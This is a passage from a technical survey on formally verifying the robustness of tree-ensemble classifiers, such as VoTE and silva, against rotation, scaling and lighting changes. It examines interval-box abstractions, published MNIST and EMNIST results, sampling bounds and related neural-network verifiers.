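A proof that an algorithm is sound does not guarantee that the program implements it correctly. Ranzato and Zanella noticed that the robustness figures from silva and VoTE differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, but could not explain why. The models were not identical, so the difference was not necessarily due to an error. Törnblom (2020), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models*, describes a project at Linköping University that compared the two tools to check their correctness. Their robustness results again differed, and the investigation uncovered bugs in both tools.

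The project description gives no details of the bugs, so it is unclear whether either tool had reported a false proof. Törnblom concludes that verification tools need independent implementations. In 2021, the two tools agreed on identical models, and both solved every image for six of the ten models. This agreement is good evidence that their results are correct, although two tools that build on the same ideas can share a mistake.

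Comparing tools creates a source of error of its own, since VoTE and silva read models in different file formats. If the conversion changes a threshold or swaps two branches, VoTE correctly verifies the wrong ensemble. To catch such errors, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani converted each silva model F to VoTE's format, converted the result back and checked that

F = conv⁻¹(conv(F)).

The check found no discrepancies, but it would miss two errors that cancel out, for instance if the conversion swapped the branches at every test and the reverse conversion swapped them back.

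While setting up this check, they noticed that the formats also store leaf values differently. VoTE models contain 64-bit floating-point numbers, while silva models contain 32-bit integers that silva normalises to 64-bit floating-point numbers during the analysis. They added the same normalisation to VoTE so that both tools would work with the same values.

Numerical precision and the order of addition can decide a close prediction. Suppose three boosted trees give class A the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and class B the scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In exact arithmetic, both classes score 0.6. A computer that adds 64-bit floating-point numbers in this order gets 0.6000000000000001 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins. If it adds the trees in the reverse order, B wins. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the two classes tie.

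Rearranging the trees in VoTE's model file to make refinement faster can change how VoTE rounds the sums, so the proof may no longer apply to a deployed model that still adds its trees in the old order.

The aircraft study needed another conversion because in the requirements the lowest-scoring action is best, while a CatBoost classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore reversed the sign of every leaf value after training. They compared plots of the advice from the ensembles and the original neural networks, and the two looked similar. A plot can reveal a gross error such as a forgotten sign reversal, but like any other test it covers only a sample of the inputs and can miss a small region where the advice is wrong.

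## Representing rotation, scaling and lighting as boxes

In most of the digit experiments so far, every pixel could change by up to one grey level. Images from a camera on a moving car change in other ways. A road sign appears rotated when the car leans on a banked road, looks smaller from a distance, and slides out of the frame as the car approaches. Sunlight and reflections can brighten some parts of the sign and darken others. People can still read the sign, but a classifier may not. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use this example to motivate their 2023 study of composite geometric perturbations, which combine a rotation, scaling or translation with a change in lighting. Their method encloses all the changed versions of an image in one box, which VoTE then verifies like any other.

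### Why a single margin fits badly

One example is a 15 × 15 pixel image with a vertical stroke, one pixel wide, down the middle column. The stroke has brightness 200 and the background 0. If the image turns by up to 10° about its centre, only 34 of the 225 pixels change. The centre pixel stays at 200, but near the ends of the stroke some pixels drop from 200 to 0, and some background pixels beside them rise from 0 to 200.

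A single margin ε must cover the largest of these changes, so it would have to be 200 for every pixel. The resulting box contains every image with brightness values between 0 and 200, including a horizontal stroke, a drawing of any digit and a completely black picture. With a margin as small as ε = 1, however, the box covers rotations of this stroke only up to about 0.04°.

Large margins are useless for any classifier. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a margin of 128 puts the uniformly grey image of brightness 128 into the box around every image. A classifier that assigns two images to different classes therefore cannot be stable on both. But a rotation that changes some pixels by more than 128 may be barely noticeable. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that a geometric transformation can far exceed a limit on pixel changes while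 people hardly see a difference.

For an ordinary margin, the verifier can use a formula to calculate the box directly from the image. No such formula exists for geometric transformations, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out, so the verifier must first compute a shape that encloses the transformed images.

### Where each pixel comes from

To rotate an image, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out which point of the old image each one shows. It therefore needs the inverse of the rotation. (Moving the old pixels forward instead would leave holes in the new image.) Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give the inverse maps that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani adopt. Let u be a pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the image and v its height above the centre. The new pixel at (u, v) shows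 the old image at

- (u cos θ + v sin θ, v cos θ − u sin θ) for a rotation by the angle θ
- (u − h, v − k) for a translation by h to the right and k upwards
- (u/(1 + s), v/(1 + s)) for a scaling by the factor 1 + s, so that s = 0.1 enlarges the image by 10%

These points usually fall between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. If x(m, n) is the old brightness at position (m, n), the brightness at a point (u′, v′) is

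I(u′, v′) = Σ x(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − n|),

where the sum runs over all pixels. A pixel counts only if it is less than one unit away in both directions, so at most four pixels contribute. Points outside the old image count as black.

Consider the stroke pixel five rows above the centre, at (0, 5), when the image turns by 10°. The inverse map gives the point (5 sin 10°, 5 cos 10°) = (0.868, 4.924), which lies between four old pixels:

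| Old pixel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 0.132 × 0.924 = 0.122 | 200 | 24.4 |
| (1, 5) | 0.868 × 0.924 = 0.802 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0.132 × 0.076 = 0.010 | 200 | 2.0 |
| (1, 4) | 0.868 × 0.076 = 0.066 | 0 | 0 |

The new brightness is about 26, down from 200. By the same calculation, the pixel to its left, at (−1, 5), brightens from 0 to about 177, so the top of the stroke has moved left.

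Interpolation also blurs the image slightly, and the blur builds up with each step. According to *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), rotations with interpolation do not compose, so two turns of 5° generally give a different image from one turn of 10°. A translation shows why. If a single pixel of brightness 200 moves half a pixel to the right, interpolation spreads it over two pixels of 100. A second half-pixel move gives three pixels of 50, 100 and 50, whereas a single move of one full pixel gives one pixel of 200. A verifier must therefore rotate the original image for every angle, as the algorithm of Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani does.

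### One interval per pixel

The method handles each pixel x in the same way. It applies the transformation in s steps, for instance at s different angles, and collects the values that the pixel takes:

λ(x) = {x₁, …, xₛ}.

The abstraction function then keeps only the smallest and the largest of them:

α(λ(x)) = (min λ(x), max λ(x)).

The change in lighting widens this interval. If ζ_L is the darkening offset and ζ_H the brightening offset, the pixel may take any value from min λ(x) − ζ_L to max λ(x) + ζ_H. The implementation stores these limits as margins relative to the pixel's original value p:

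ε_L = (min λ(x) − ζ_L) − p and ε_H = (max λ(x) + ζ_H) − p.

In the paper's example, a pixel with original value p = 5 takes the values {6, 2, 3, 1, 4} as the image turns from 0° to 5° in five steps. The minimum is 1 and the maximum is 6, so with both offsets equal to 1, the limits are 0 and 7. The margins are therefore (−5, 2), and adding them to p gives the interval (0, 7). The paper writes this interval with round brackets, but its definition of stability includes both end points.

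The value of p cancels out when VoTE adds the margins back, so it has no effect on the interval. What is new compared with ε is that every pixel has its own pair of margins. For the stroke with offsets of 2 and 3, rotations of up to 10° give these intervals:

| Pixel | Values under rotation | Interval with lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the stroke, (0, 0) | 200 | [198, 203] |
| Stroke, (0, 5) | 26 to 200 | [24, 203] |
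| Beside the stroke, (−1, 5) | 0 to 177 | [−2, 180] |
| Empty background, (5, 0) | 0 | [−2, 3] |

The printed formula does not cut the intervals off at 0 and 255, and some brightness values here are negative. This is harmless for tree ensembles because training places thresholds between values that occur in the data. A pixel with brightness −2 therefore gets the same result on every threshold test as one with brightness 0.

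The offsets also simplify the usual model of lighting, which applies one contrast factor and one brightness shift to the whole image. With the offsets, each pixel can become lighter or darker independently. This suits partial reflections on a sign, but it also enlarges the box.

VoTE takes the 784 intervals of an MNIST image as a single box, and an extended property checker computes the four rates. Such a box depends on a finite number of sampled angles and contains many images that no rotation produces.

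Building the boxes for 10,000 test images, with 1,001 angles per image, requires about ten million rotations. The algorithm as printed rotates the whole image again for every pixel, which makes 784 times as many. It would be more efficient to rotate the image once per angle and update the minimum and maximum of all pixels together.

### Rotated digits

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani first applied the method to MNIST. The images turned by 0° to 10° in 1,001 steps, about 0.01° apart, with offsets of 2 for darkening and 3 for brightening. To give the models a fair chance, they doubled the training data to 120,000 images by adding copies with random rotations between −10° and 10°. They trained random forests with scikit-learn and boosted models with CatBoost, then verified 10,000 test images on a laptop with a Core i7 processor:

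| Depth | Trees | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, boosted | Robustness, forest | Robustness, boosted | Time, forest | Time, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 51.26% | 61.75% | 14.36% | 13.61% | 0.21 s | 0.40 s |
| 3 | 5 | 57.26% | 71.60% | 7.03% | 15.81% | 0.22 s | 0.26 s |
| 5 | 5 | 76.59% | 79.56% | 2.75% | 40.89% | 0.22 s | 0.26 s |
| 5 | 10 | 80.23% | 87.16% | 0.69% | 31.00% | 0.23 s | 0.56 s |
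| 5 | 15 | 81.95% | 89.94% | 0.88% | 23.74% | 0.36 s | 13.33 s |
| 5 | 20 | 83.20% | 91.61% | 1.37% | 20.21% | 1.81 s | 168.12 s |

The largest boosted model classified 91.61% of the digits correctly but was robust on only 20.21%. For the other 71.40% that it classified correctly, VoTE found a point in the box with a different class. At depth 5, every forest was robust on less than 3% of the images. With 20 trees, the boosted models were robust on about 15 times as many images as the forests, so the paper understates the difference when it describes them as slightly better.

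According to the paper, adding trees improves accuracy but lowers robustness, which indicates overfitting. The boosted models of depth 5 follow this pattern, but the forests do not quite, since their robustness rises again from 10 to 20 trees. Overfitting is also a doubtful explanation when accuracy on the test images keeps improving. A simpler explanation is that each additional tree adds thresholds, and each threshold inside a pixel's interval is another point where the prediction can change.

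Some of the instability may come from the lighting offsets rather than the rotation. The offsets alone let every pixel change by at least two grey levels in either direction, so each box contains the whole box for a margin of one grey level. At a margin of one, Ranzato and Zanella's forest of five trees with depth 5 was robust on 18.0% of the digits. The forest of the same size here has nearly the same accuracy but a robustness of 2.75%. If the brightness can rise by 3, a test for whether a pixel is blank, with a threshold of 0.5 for example, can have either outcome on every blank pixel. The study reports no results for rotation or lighting alone, so how much each contributes is unknown.

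The augmented training data contained rotated images but no changes in lighting. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that adding images with both changes may help. They also consider their results consistent with an earlier finding that augmentation does not necessarily improve the robustness of neural networks much. Robustness was low in their experiments after augmentation, but they did not test models trained on the original data alone, so they cannot show how much augmentation contributed.

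### Scaled letters

The second case study used EMNIST-Letters, a collection of 145,600 handwritten letters in 26 classes, with images of the same size as MNIST. The scale varied by ±10% in 201 steps, with the same lighting offsets, and randomly scaled copies doubled the training data to 249,600 images. Again, the test covered 10,000 images:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, boosted | Robustness, forest | Robustness, boosted | Time, forest | Time, boosted |
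|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30.85% | 36.44% | 2.34% | 1.55% | 0.22 s | 0.19 s |
| 3 | 5 | 35.39% | 43.92% | 1.72% | 1.43% | 0.24 s | 0.22 s |
| 5 | 5 | 45.83% | 50.75% | 3.46% | 2.23% | 0.23 s | 0.26 s |
| 5 | 10 | 51.27% | 61.83% | 2.99% | 0.68% | 0.33 s | 0.79 s |
| 5 | 15 | 53.42% | 68.04% | 2.83% | 0.13% | 2.01 s | 21.50 s |
| 5 | 20 | 54.41% | 71.56% | 3.51% | 0.10% | 6.10 s | 264.69 s |

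The boosted ensemble of 20 trees was the most accurate model and the least robust. It classified 71.56% of the letters correctly, but its prediction was provably stable on only ten images (0.10%). The forests were now more robust than the boosted models at every size, although none reached 4% robustness.

For this boosted ensemble, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the verification with scaling ranges of ±2%, ±4%, ±6%, ±8% and ±10%. As the range grew, robustness fell and the running time rose. They attribute this to the growing number of perturbed pixels, but the lighting offsets already affect every pixel at the smallest range, so the wider ranges mainly widen the intervals. Robustness cannot rise as the range grows if the steps for the wider range include those for the narrower one, because each new box then contains the old one.

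A wide range also makes the requirement questionable, since a strongly rotated or shrunken image may no longer match its label. The paper therefore recommends having a domain expert choose small ranges.

Vulnerability, the share of images with a stable but wrong prediction, is zero in all 24 experiments. This is surprising for such weak models. The smallest forest misclassified 6,915 letters, and none of these predictions was stable, whereas 234 correct ones were. The zeros would follow automatically if the checker compared the possible classes with the correct label instead of the original prediction, because every misclassified image would then fail. However, the paper defines stability by the original prediction and does not explain the zeros. The robustness figures would be the same either way, since the label and the prediction agree on correctly classified images.

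### What the running times measure

Most runs took less than a second for 10,000 images. These times evidently exclude the ten million rotations needed to build the boxes for the digits. They are also little guide to how long it takes to prove stability, because nearly all the images failed, and a failure can end the search early. With the 20-tree forest on the digits, 9,863 of the 10,000 images failed, and VoTE took 1.81 seconds in total.

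But failures are not always quick to find. The run on the boosted letter model took 265 seconds even though 9,990 images failed. The paper does not give times for single images, so it is unclear how much of that time went to the ten proofs.

The models are also small, as Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge, with at most 20 trees and a maximum depth of 5. With a margin of one grey level, VoTE verified a boosted model of 100 trees with depth 10 in 83 seconds, about half the time it needed here for 20 trees of depth 5. The computers differ, but hardly enough to explain this. Wider intervals contain more thresholds, so a box reaches more leaves and its bounds become looser.

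Time also rose steeply with the number of trees. For the boosted digit models, going from 10 to 15 trees multiplied the time by 24, and going from 15 to 20 multiplied it by about 13. If each additional five trees multiplied it by 12, a 40-tree model would take around 40 days. This is a crude extrapolation, and the factor may well keep falling. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also found steep growth with depth and number of trees for random forests under an ordinary margin. Using a tenth of the trees made its procedure 10 to over 1,000 times more efficient.

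Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani say the problem of larger models is resolvable because VoTE can run in parallel, although they did not run it in parallel in their own experiments. However, with runtime growing twelvefold for every five trees added, the speed-up measured on 32 cores would allow only six or seven more trees.

### Narrower ranges and sloping bounds

Per-pixel intervals can give much better results than these. Yang and colleagues used them to verify neural networks on MNIST under scaling by ±5%, rotation by ±5°, contrast changes of ±5% and brightness changes of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5 grey levels). They proved robustness for 92.6% of the 10,000 test images, with an accuracy of 99.1%.

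Unlike in the tree experiments, Yang and colleagues trained their networks specifically to pass this verification and divided the range of transformations into small pieces, with a separate box for each. The combined perturbation required 3,200 boxes per image, with rotation divided into pieces of 0.125° and scaling into pieces of 0.5%. An image is robust if every box passes. Their method took only 4.8 milliseconds per image because it runs on a graphics processor and calculates the interpolation weights once for all images.

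Dividing the rotation range helps because it restores part of the connection between pixels. In the stroke image, the box for 0° to 10° lets pixels (0, 5) and (−1, 5) both be almost black, which breaks the stroke. If the first piece covers only 0° to 1°, the two pixels' values without lighting stay within [182, 200] and [0, 18] respectively, so the stroke remains whole. VoTE could verify these pieces one by one because each is an ordinary box, but Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used a single box for the whole range.

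Other verifiers for neural networks keep the angle in the description. They enclose each pixel's value between two straight lines,

A₁θ + B₁ ≤ value ≤ A₂θ + B₂,

with separate numbers A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂ for each pixel. These lines record that (0, 5) darkens while (−1, 5) brightens. Plain intervals are the special case A₁ = A₂ = 0, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes such lines up to 526 times faster than its predecessor DeepG. They intend it for networks that detect runways while an aircraft is landing. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replace each line with several connected segments, which fit the curve more closely and settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

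VoTE cannot directly take a region between sloping lines as input because the region is not a box. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani list tighter shapes and better orders for splitting on the trees as future work.

### Tree ensembles since 2023

No later study appears to have addressed formal verification of tree ensembles against rotation or scaling. The publication list on Linköping University's *Valency Oscar Colaco* page runs to 2026 and contains no follow-up. Colaco's later papers mainly concern attempts to evade intrusion detection systems, including those in cars.

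*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) studies rotated MNIST digits with an ensemble of trees, but it relies on tests rather than proofs. The task is to predict the length of a digit's outline, which should not change when the digit is rotated. At deployment, the method tries a small set of candidate rotations, chooses the one in which the forest is most confident, and predicts from that. For orientations between the candidates, the only evidence is from tests.

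Research on tabular data has moved towards changes with a plain meaning. One example, from a talk at QuantFormal (2025), is whether a loan decision can flip when only the applicant's age changes. This is a sensitivity question with the added condition that one application scores below −gap and the other above +gap, for a given positive gap. Because only one feature changes, the changed versions for any one applicant already form a box, and the verifier can describe them without interpolation or sampled steps.

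## What a geometric verdict proves

VoTE's verdict is exact for the box it receives, but the original question was about rotated images. A "stable" verdict covers every rotation in the range only if the box contains every rotated image, including those at angles nobody sampled. An "unstable" verdict shows that some input in the box violates stability, but a rotation changes the prediction only if at least one such input is a rotated image.

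### Angles between the sampled steps

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani rotate each digit to 1,001 angles between 0° and 10° and record the smallest and largest value of every pixel. They accurately describe the result as a verdict on all the images in this series, but a real road sign can lean at any angle. A finer grid still leaves gaps between the angles. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, imagine an attacker who tries a million angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the attack fails at 30° and 30.00009°, it may succeed at an angle in between.

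A proof for all angles needs a limit on how much a pixel can change between one step and the next. The 2023 study does not give this limit, but it can be found with a short calculation. The calculation assumes 28 × 28-pixel images with brightness from 0 to 255, bilinear interpolation with black outside the image, no rounding of the rotated image, and evenly spaced steps that include both ends of the range.

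1. The interpolated brightness changes by at most 255 for each pixel of horizontal movement, and by at most 255 for each pixel of vertical movement.
2. As the image turns, the point (u′, v′) that a new pixel shows moves around the centre. Per radian, it moves |v′| pixels horizontally and |u′| vertically. For a corner pixel these add up to at most 13.5 + 13.5 = 27, and for all other pixels to less.
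3. The brightness therefore changes by at most 255 × 27 = 6,885 grey levels per radian, or about 120 per degree.
4. Every angle lies within half a step, 0.005°, of a sampled angle. The pixel is then within about 0.6 grey levels of a sampled value.

The limit in step 3 is a Lipschitz constant, a number that a function's rate of change never exceeds. The brightness has kinks where the point crosses a row or column of old pixels, but Batten and colleagues prove that the slopes elsewhere are enough to determine the constant.

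The lighting offsets extend each interval by 2 grey levels at the bottom and 3 at the top, which is more than the sampling error of 0.6. The box therefore contains every rotation between 0° and 10°, and a stable verdict holds for all of them. At an angle between two steps, however, the sampling error takes up part of the lighting range, so the proof is certain to cover only darkening of up to 1.4 grey levels and brightening of up to 2.4.

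For scaling, the steps are 0.1% apart. The point a pixel shows moves fastest at the smallest scale, s = 0.9, where its horizontal and vertical speeds add up to at most 27/0.9 = 30 pixels per unit of s. The pixel's brightness therefore changes by at most 255 × 30 = 7,650 grey levels per unit of s, or about 3.8 over half a step. This exceeds both offsets, so the general bound is too loose to prove that the box contains every scaled image. Steps of about 0.05% would bring the bound below 2.

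The published proofs still hold for this particular grid, but only narrowly. Between two steps, a pixel can go noticeably above or below both sampled values only at a kink; elsewhere the effect is below 0.04 grey levels. Pixel coordinates are 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 13.5, so kinks occur only at scale factors that are ratios of these coordinates, such as 9.5/10.5 ≈ 0.9048. Within ±10% there are few such factors, and each lies within 0.024 percentage points of a sampled one. The worst case is a single white pixel at (10.5, 10.5) on a black background. At the factor 9.5/10.5, the new pixel at (9.5, 9.5) has the full brightness of 255, but at the nearest sampled factor, 0.905, it has a brightness of 253.6.

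The error is about 1.4 grey levels, which both offsets are large enough to cover. Between the steps, this leaves a proved lighting range of only about half a grey level of darkening and 1.5 of brightening. Other image sizes or step widths could put a kink in the middle of a step, so the general bound is safer. A verifier can avoid this problem by widening each interval by the sampling error before adding the lighting offsets.

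### Images that no rotation produces

The inference from "unstable on the box" fails for a different reason, and finer sampling does not help. Suppose that during a rotation, pixel a rises evenly from 0 to 10 while pixel b falls evenly from 10 to 0. An ensemble of three trees predicts class A if their outputs sum to a positive number and class B otherwise. Tree 1 always outputs +1. Tree 2 outputs −1 if a exceeds 6 and +1 otherwise, and tree 3 applies the same rule to b.

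| Input | a | b | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rotation | 0 | 10 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| End of the rotation | 10 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Corner of the box | 10 | 10 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two pixels add up to 10 at every angle, so they can never both exceed 6, and the prediction is always A. But the abstraction function keeps only the range of each pixel and loses the fact that they add up to 10. Its box, [0, 10] × [0, 10], contains the point (10, 10), where the class changes to B. VoTE would correctly report that the ensemble is unstable on the box, but no rotation produces the counterexample.

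Splitting the rotation in half removes this counterexample. In the first half, a stays within [0, 5] and b within [5, 10], so tree 2 always gives +1 and the sum is at least 1. The second half is the mirror image. Both boxes pass, and together they prove stability for the whole rotation.

The fragility reported in the 2023 study is therefore an upper limit on the fragility under rotation alone. For the boosted digit model with 20 trees, the reported figure was 71.4%, and the true figure for rotation could be anywhere from zero to 71.4%. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani rely only on results for the boxes when they conclude that tree ensembles perform "spectacularly poorly" on images with composite perturbations. They could have obtained a lower limit with little computation by running each classifier on the 1,001 rotated copies of every digit, since one misclassified copy proves that a correctly classified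 digit is unstable.

One argument for the single box is that lighting is often uneven, as with reflections on a road sign, and independent intervals allow for this. In the small example, brightening the halfway image (5, 5) by 3, the maximum allowed, gives (8, 8), which gets class B. The instability is therefore genuine for the composite perturbation, although rotation alone does not change the class.

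This reply covers only deviations no larger than the offsets. For the vertical stroke described earlier, the values of pixels (0, 5) and (−1, 5) add up to at least 200 at every angle up to 10°. But even before the lighting offsets are applied, the box includes an image in which one pixel is 26 and the other is 0. To produce that image from a rotated stroke, the lighting would have to darken at least one of the two pixels by about 87 grey levels, while the stated offset is only 2. Someone who expects reflections that strong should verify with a larger offset.

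The printed counterexamples suggest that lighting matters a good deal. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the changes in them as almost invisible to the naked eye, and so mark them in pink. If the changes are no more than 2 or 3 grey levels, uneven lighting can produce them on the unrotated digit. The counterexamples would then be real failures, but not evidence about rotation.

### How much the lost connection can cost

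Experiments with neural networks give an idea of how many failures can come from the shape of the input set. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, passed two descriptions of the same transformed images to the same network verifier. One consisted of an interval for each pixel, the other of the sloping lines that their tool DeepG computes. They divided the range of transformations into the same pieces for both. They also tried 100 random transformations of each image as an attack. These are the results for MNIST, as shares of the correctly classified images in a sample of 100:

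| Transformation | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Translation by ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |

Under rotation, the network was robust on at least 80.7% of the images, but the intervals could not prove it. This percentage can't be assumed to hold for trees, because the intervals here came from interval arithmetic, which makes them wider than the range between the smallest and largest values that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani record, and because the network verifier is itself incomplete. Still, a failure to prove robustness with intervals is weak evidence that a rotation can fool the model.

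### Splitting the range

Narrower pieces restore some of the connection between pixels, as the small example showed. How narrow they have to be depends on the images. Yang and colleagues divided rotations of MNIST digits into pieces of 0.25°, which gave pixel intervals with an average width of about 2.6 grey levels (0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a maximum of about 32 grey levels. At that size, a 10° range would require 40 boxes per digit. The lighting offsets would add 5 grey levels to every interval, so lighting would on average widen the intervals more than rotation does.

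Because the offsets remain in every piece, splitting the angles cannot help an image on which lighting alone changes the prediction. The splitting can also go on forever. Suppose tree 2 gives −1 if a exceeds 10/3, and tree 3 gives −1 if b exceeds 20/3. Pixel a rises to its threshold exactly one third of the way through the rotation, just as b falls to its own, so the two never exceed their thresholds together. Repeated halving never cuts the range at one third, so the piece around that angle always has a box with a corner where both pixels exceed their thresholds.

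Researchers disagree about whether splitting is worth the extra computation. Batten and colleagues object that it requires a separate run of the verifier for each piece, which can be extremely slow, and prefer a tighter description of the whole range. Without splitting, they proved robustness for 48% of 50 MNIST images on a convolutional network under rotations of up to 10° using piecewise lines, compared with 20% using single lines. Cohen and colleagues found that small pieces gave better results once each run was fast. On 100 digits with rotations of ±30°, their tool proved robustness for 86% with pieces of 6°, less than the 91% that Batten and colleagues had achieved with pieces of that size. With pieces of 1°, it proved robustness for 98%, all the correctly classified images, in 0.4 seconds per image.

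For trees, the running time is hard to predict. A narrow box contains fewer thresholds, reaches fewer leaves and has tighter bounds, so 40 narrow boxes may take less time than one wide box that VoTE has to refine repeatedly. In the 2023 study, running times were shorter for smaller scaling ranges, which is some evidence for this, but the study did not combine small ranges to cover a large one.

### Sound bounds for neural networks

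DeepG starts from samples, as Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani do, but then corrects for the angles in between. Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of a digit that turns by up to π/4, or 45°. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The method finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. Fit the line that lies below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. Here it is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle.
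2. Find a limit on how far this line rises above the true curve. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, although no pixel can be brighter than 1, so it is not yet a valid bound. The method finds an excess of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lower the line by the sum of the two. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies below the pixel's value at every angle.

The second step is Lipschitz optimisation. On any interval of angles, the excess is at most its value at the midpoint plus the steepest possible slope times half the interval's width. The method repeatedly splits the interval with the highest such bound until no bound exceeds the largest measured excess by more than the tolerance. A similar calculation gives the upper line.

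Semantify-NN, the tool of Mohapatra and colleagues, puts extra layers in front of the network to apply the transformation, so the enlarged network takes the angle or the change in colour as its input. The perturbation set then has one or two dimensions instead of one for each pixel, and an ordinary verifier can handle it. For brightness and contrast, the extra layers compute (1 + c)x + b and clip the result to between 0 and 1, which standard network units do exactly. Transformations with finitely many cases, such as shifts by whole pixels, need no abstraction because the tool can try them all.

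Rotation is harder because its layers contain sines, cosines and products. The verifier has to enclose each operation separately, and the errors accumulate. Cohen and colleagues say this is why Semantify-NN is less precise than DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once. Mohapatra and colleagues still proved robustness for ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than they could when they converted the same perturbations into pixel margins. Splitting the input range increased these ranges by another 100 to 300%.

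Yang and colleagues also calculate with whole ranges, but they keep only an interval for each pixel. Their example is a 3 × 3 image scaled by ±2%. The upper left pixel has the value 0.55, its two direct neighbours have 0.50 and 0.53, and its diagonal neighbour has 0.49. The pixel's own weight lies between 0.96 and 1, and each direct neighbour's weight lies between 0 and 0.02. Interval arithmetic combines these into [0.53, 0.57]. The true values only reach 0.55, because the neighbours gain weight only when the pixel itself loses it. The interval is wider than necessary but sound without any sampling.

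Yang and colleagues train the network on such intervals to make them sufficient, a method they call certified geometric training. Their verifier does much worse on networks without this training. For rotations of ±10° on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that Yang's verifier never verified more than 23% of the images, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree. Cohen's own tool verified 65% with pieces of 1°.

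That tool, Super-DeepG (2026), is the most recent successor to DeepG. It replaces the search for the first line with a formula. The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up and fit better. The tool therefore tries each sample as the point of contact and keeps the best result, and ten samples are usually enough.

It also replaces repeated splitting with a single pass over N equal stretches. For a range of width w, a Lipschitz constant L and a tolerance ε, it requires

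N ≥ L·w / (2ε).

With 6,885 grey levels per radian, a range of 10° and a tolerance of 0.6, this gives about 1,000 stretches, consistent with the 1,001 angles for the digits. The 526-fold speed-up comes partly from hardware, because Super-DeepG ran on a GPU while DeepG ran on a CPU, as it cannot use a GPU.

### From pixels to the angle

Two of these ideas would work without changes to VoTE. DeepG's correction, applied to horizontal lines, and the interval arithmetic of Yang and colleagues both give sound intervals for any number of samples. Since VoTE is complete on every box, verification would lose precision only when enclosing the images in boxes, whereas network verifiers usually lose more when analyzing the model.

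VoTE cannot take sloping lines as input, but it could use them to reject spurious counterexamples. In the small example, a can exceed 6 only after 60% of the rotation, and b can exceed 6 only before 40%. No angle satisfies both, so no rotated image lies in a box where both pixels exceed 6. VoTE's property checker could therefore return Pass for such a box and let the search continue. This would serve the same purpose as counterexample-guided refinement.

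When rotation is the only transformation, a verifier can check a tree ensemble exactly, without abstraction. Each test compares one pixel with a threshold, and the pixel's value depends only on the angle, so the test's result can change only at angles where that value crosses the threshold. If the verifier finds these angles for all tests, the ensemble's output is constant between any two neighbouring ones. Running the ensemble once at each of these angles and once in each interval between them therefore gives its output for every angle.

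In the small example, the marks lie at 40% and 60% of the rotation, and the sums in the three gaps are 1, 3 and 1. The version with thresholds at 10/3 and 20/3, which repeated halving could not settle, has a single mark at one third. The boosted digit model with 20 trees of depth 5 has at most 100 different tests if CatBoost built its usual symmetric trees. About 30 marks per test within 10° is a generous estimate, since most pixels will cross a threshold far less often. At that rate, each image has about 3,000 marks and needs about 6,000 predictions.

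This approach can also handle uneven lighting, although the problem becomes harder. At any fixed angle, the possible images form a box around the rotated image, from 2 grey levels below each pixel to 3 above. The combinations of leaves that this box reaches change only when one of its faces passes a threshold, which at most doubles the number of marks. Running VoTE once at each mark and once in each gap between marks would therefore decide the composite perturbation exactly, with no spurious counterexamples. Each run could still take exponential time, because the pixels vary independently within the lighting offsets.

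Neither VoTE nor silva works this way, and the argument has not been tested in practice. An implementation would have to compute the marks with guaranteed precision, since a small rounding error could put two of them in the wrong order. With two parameters, such as the horizontal and vertical shift in a translation, the marks become curves that divide a plane into regions. Sound bounds on small pieces of the plane are probably easier to compute than those regions.

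## Other verifiers for the same problem

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani passed their boxes only to VoTE, but other verifiers could use them too. Most of these tools look for the largest margin at which an input stays stable, rather than checking a given margin ε. Chen and colleagues point out that a verifier for a single margin can also approximate this largest margin by binary search over ε.

### Integer programming

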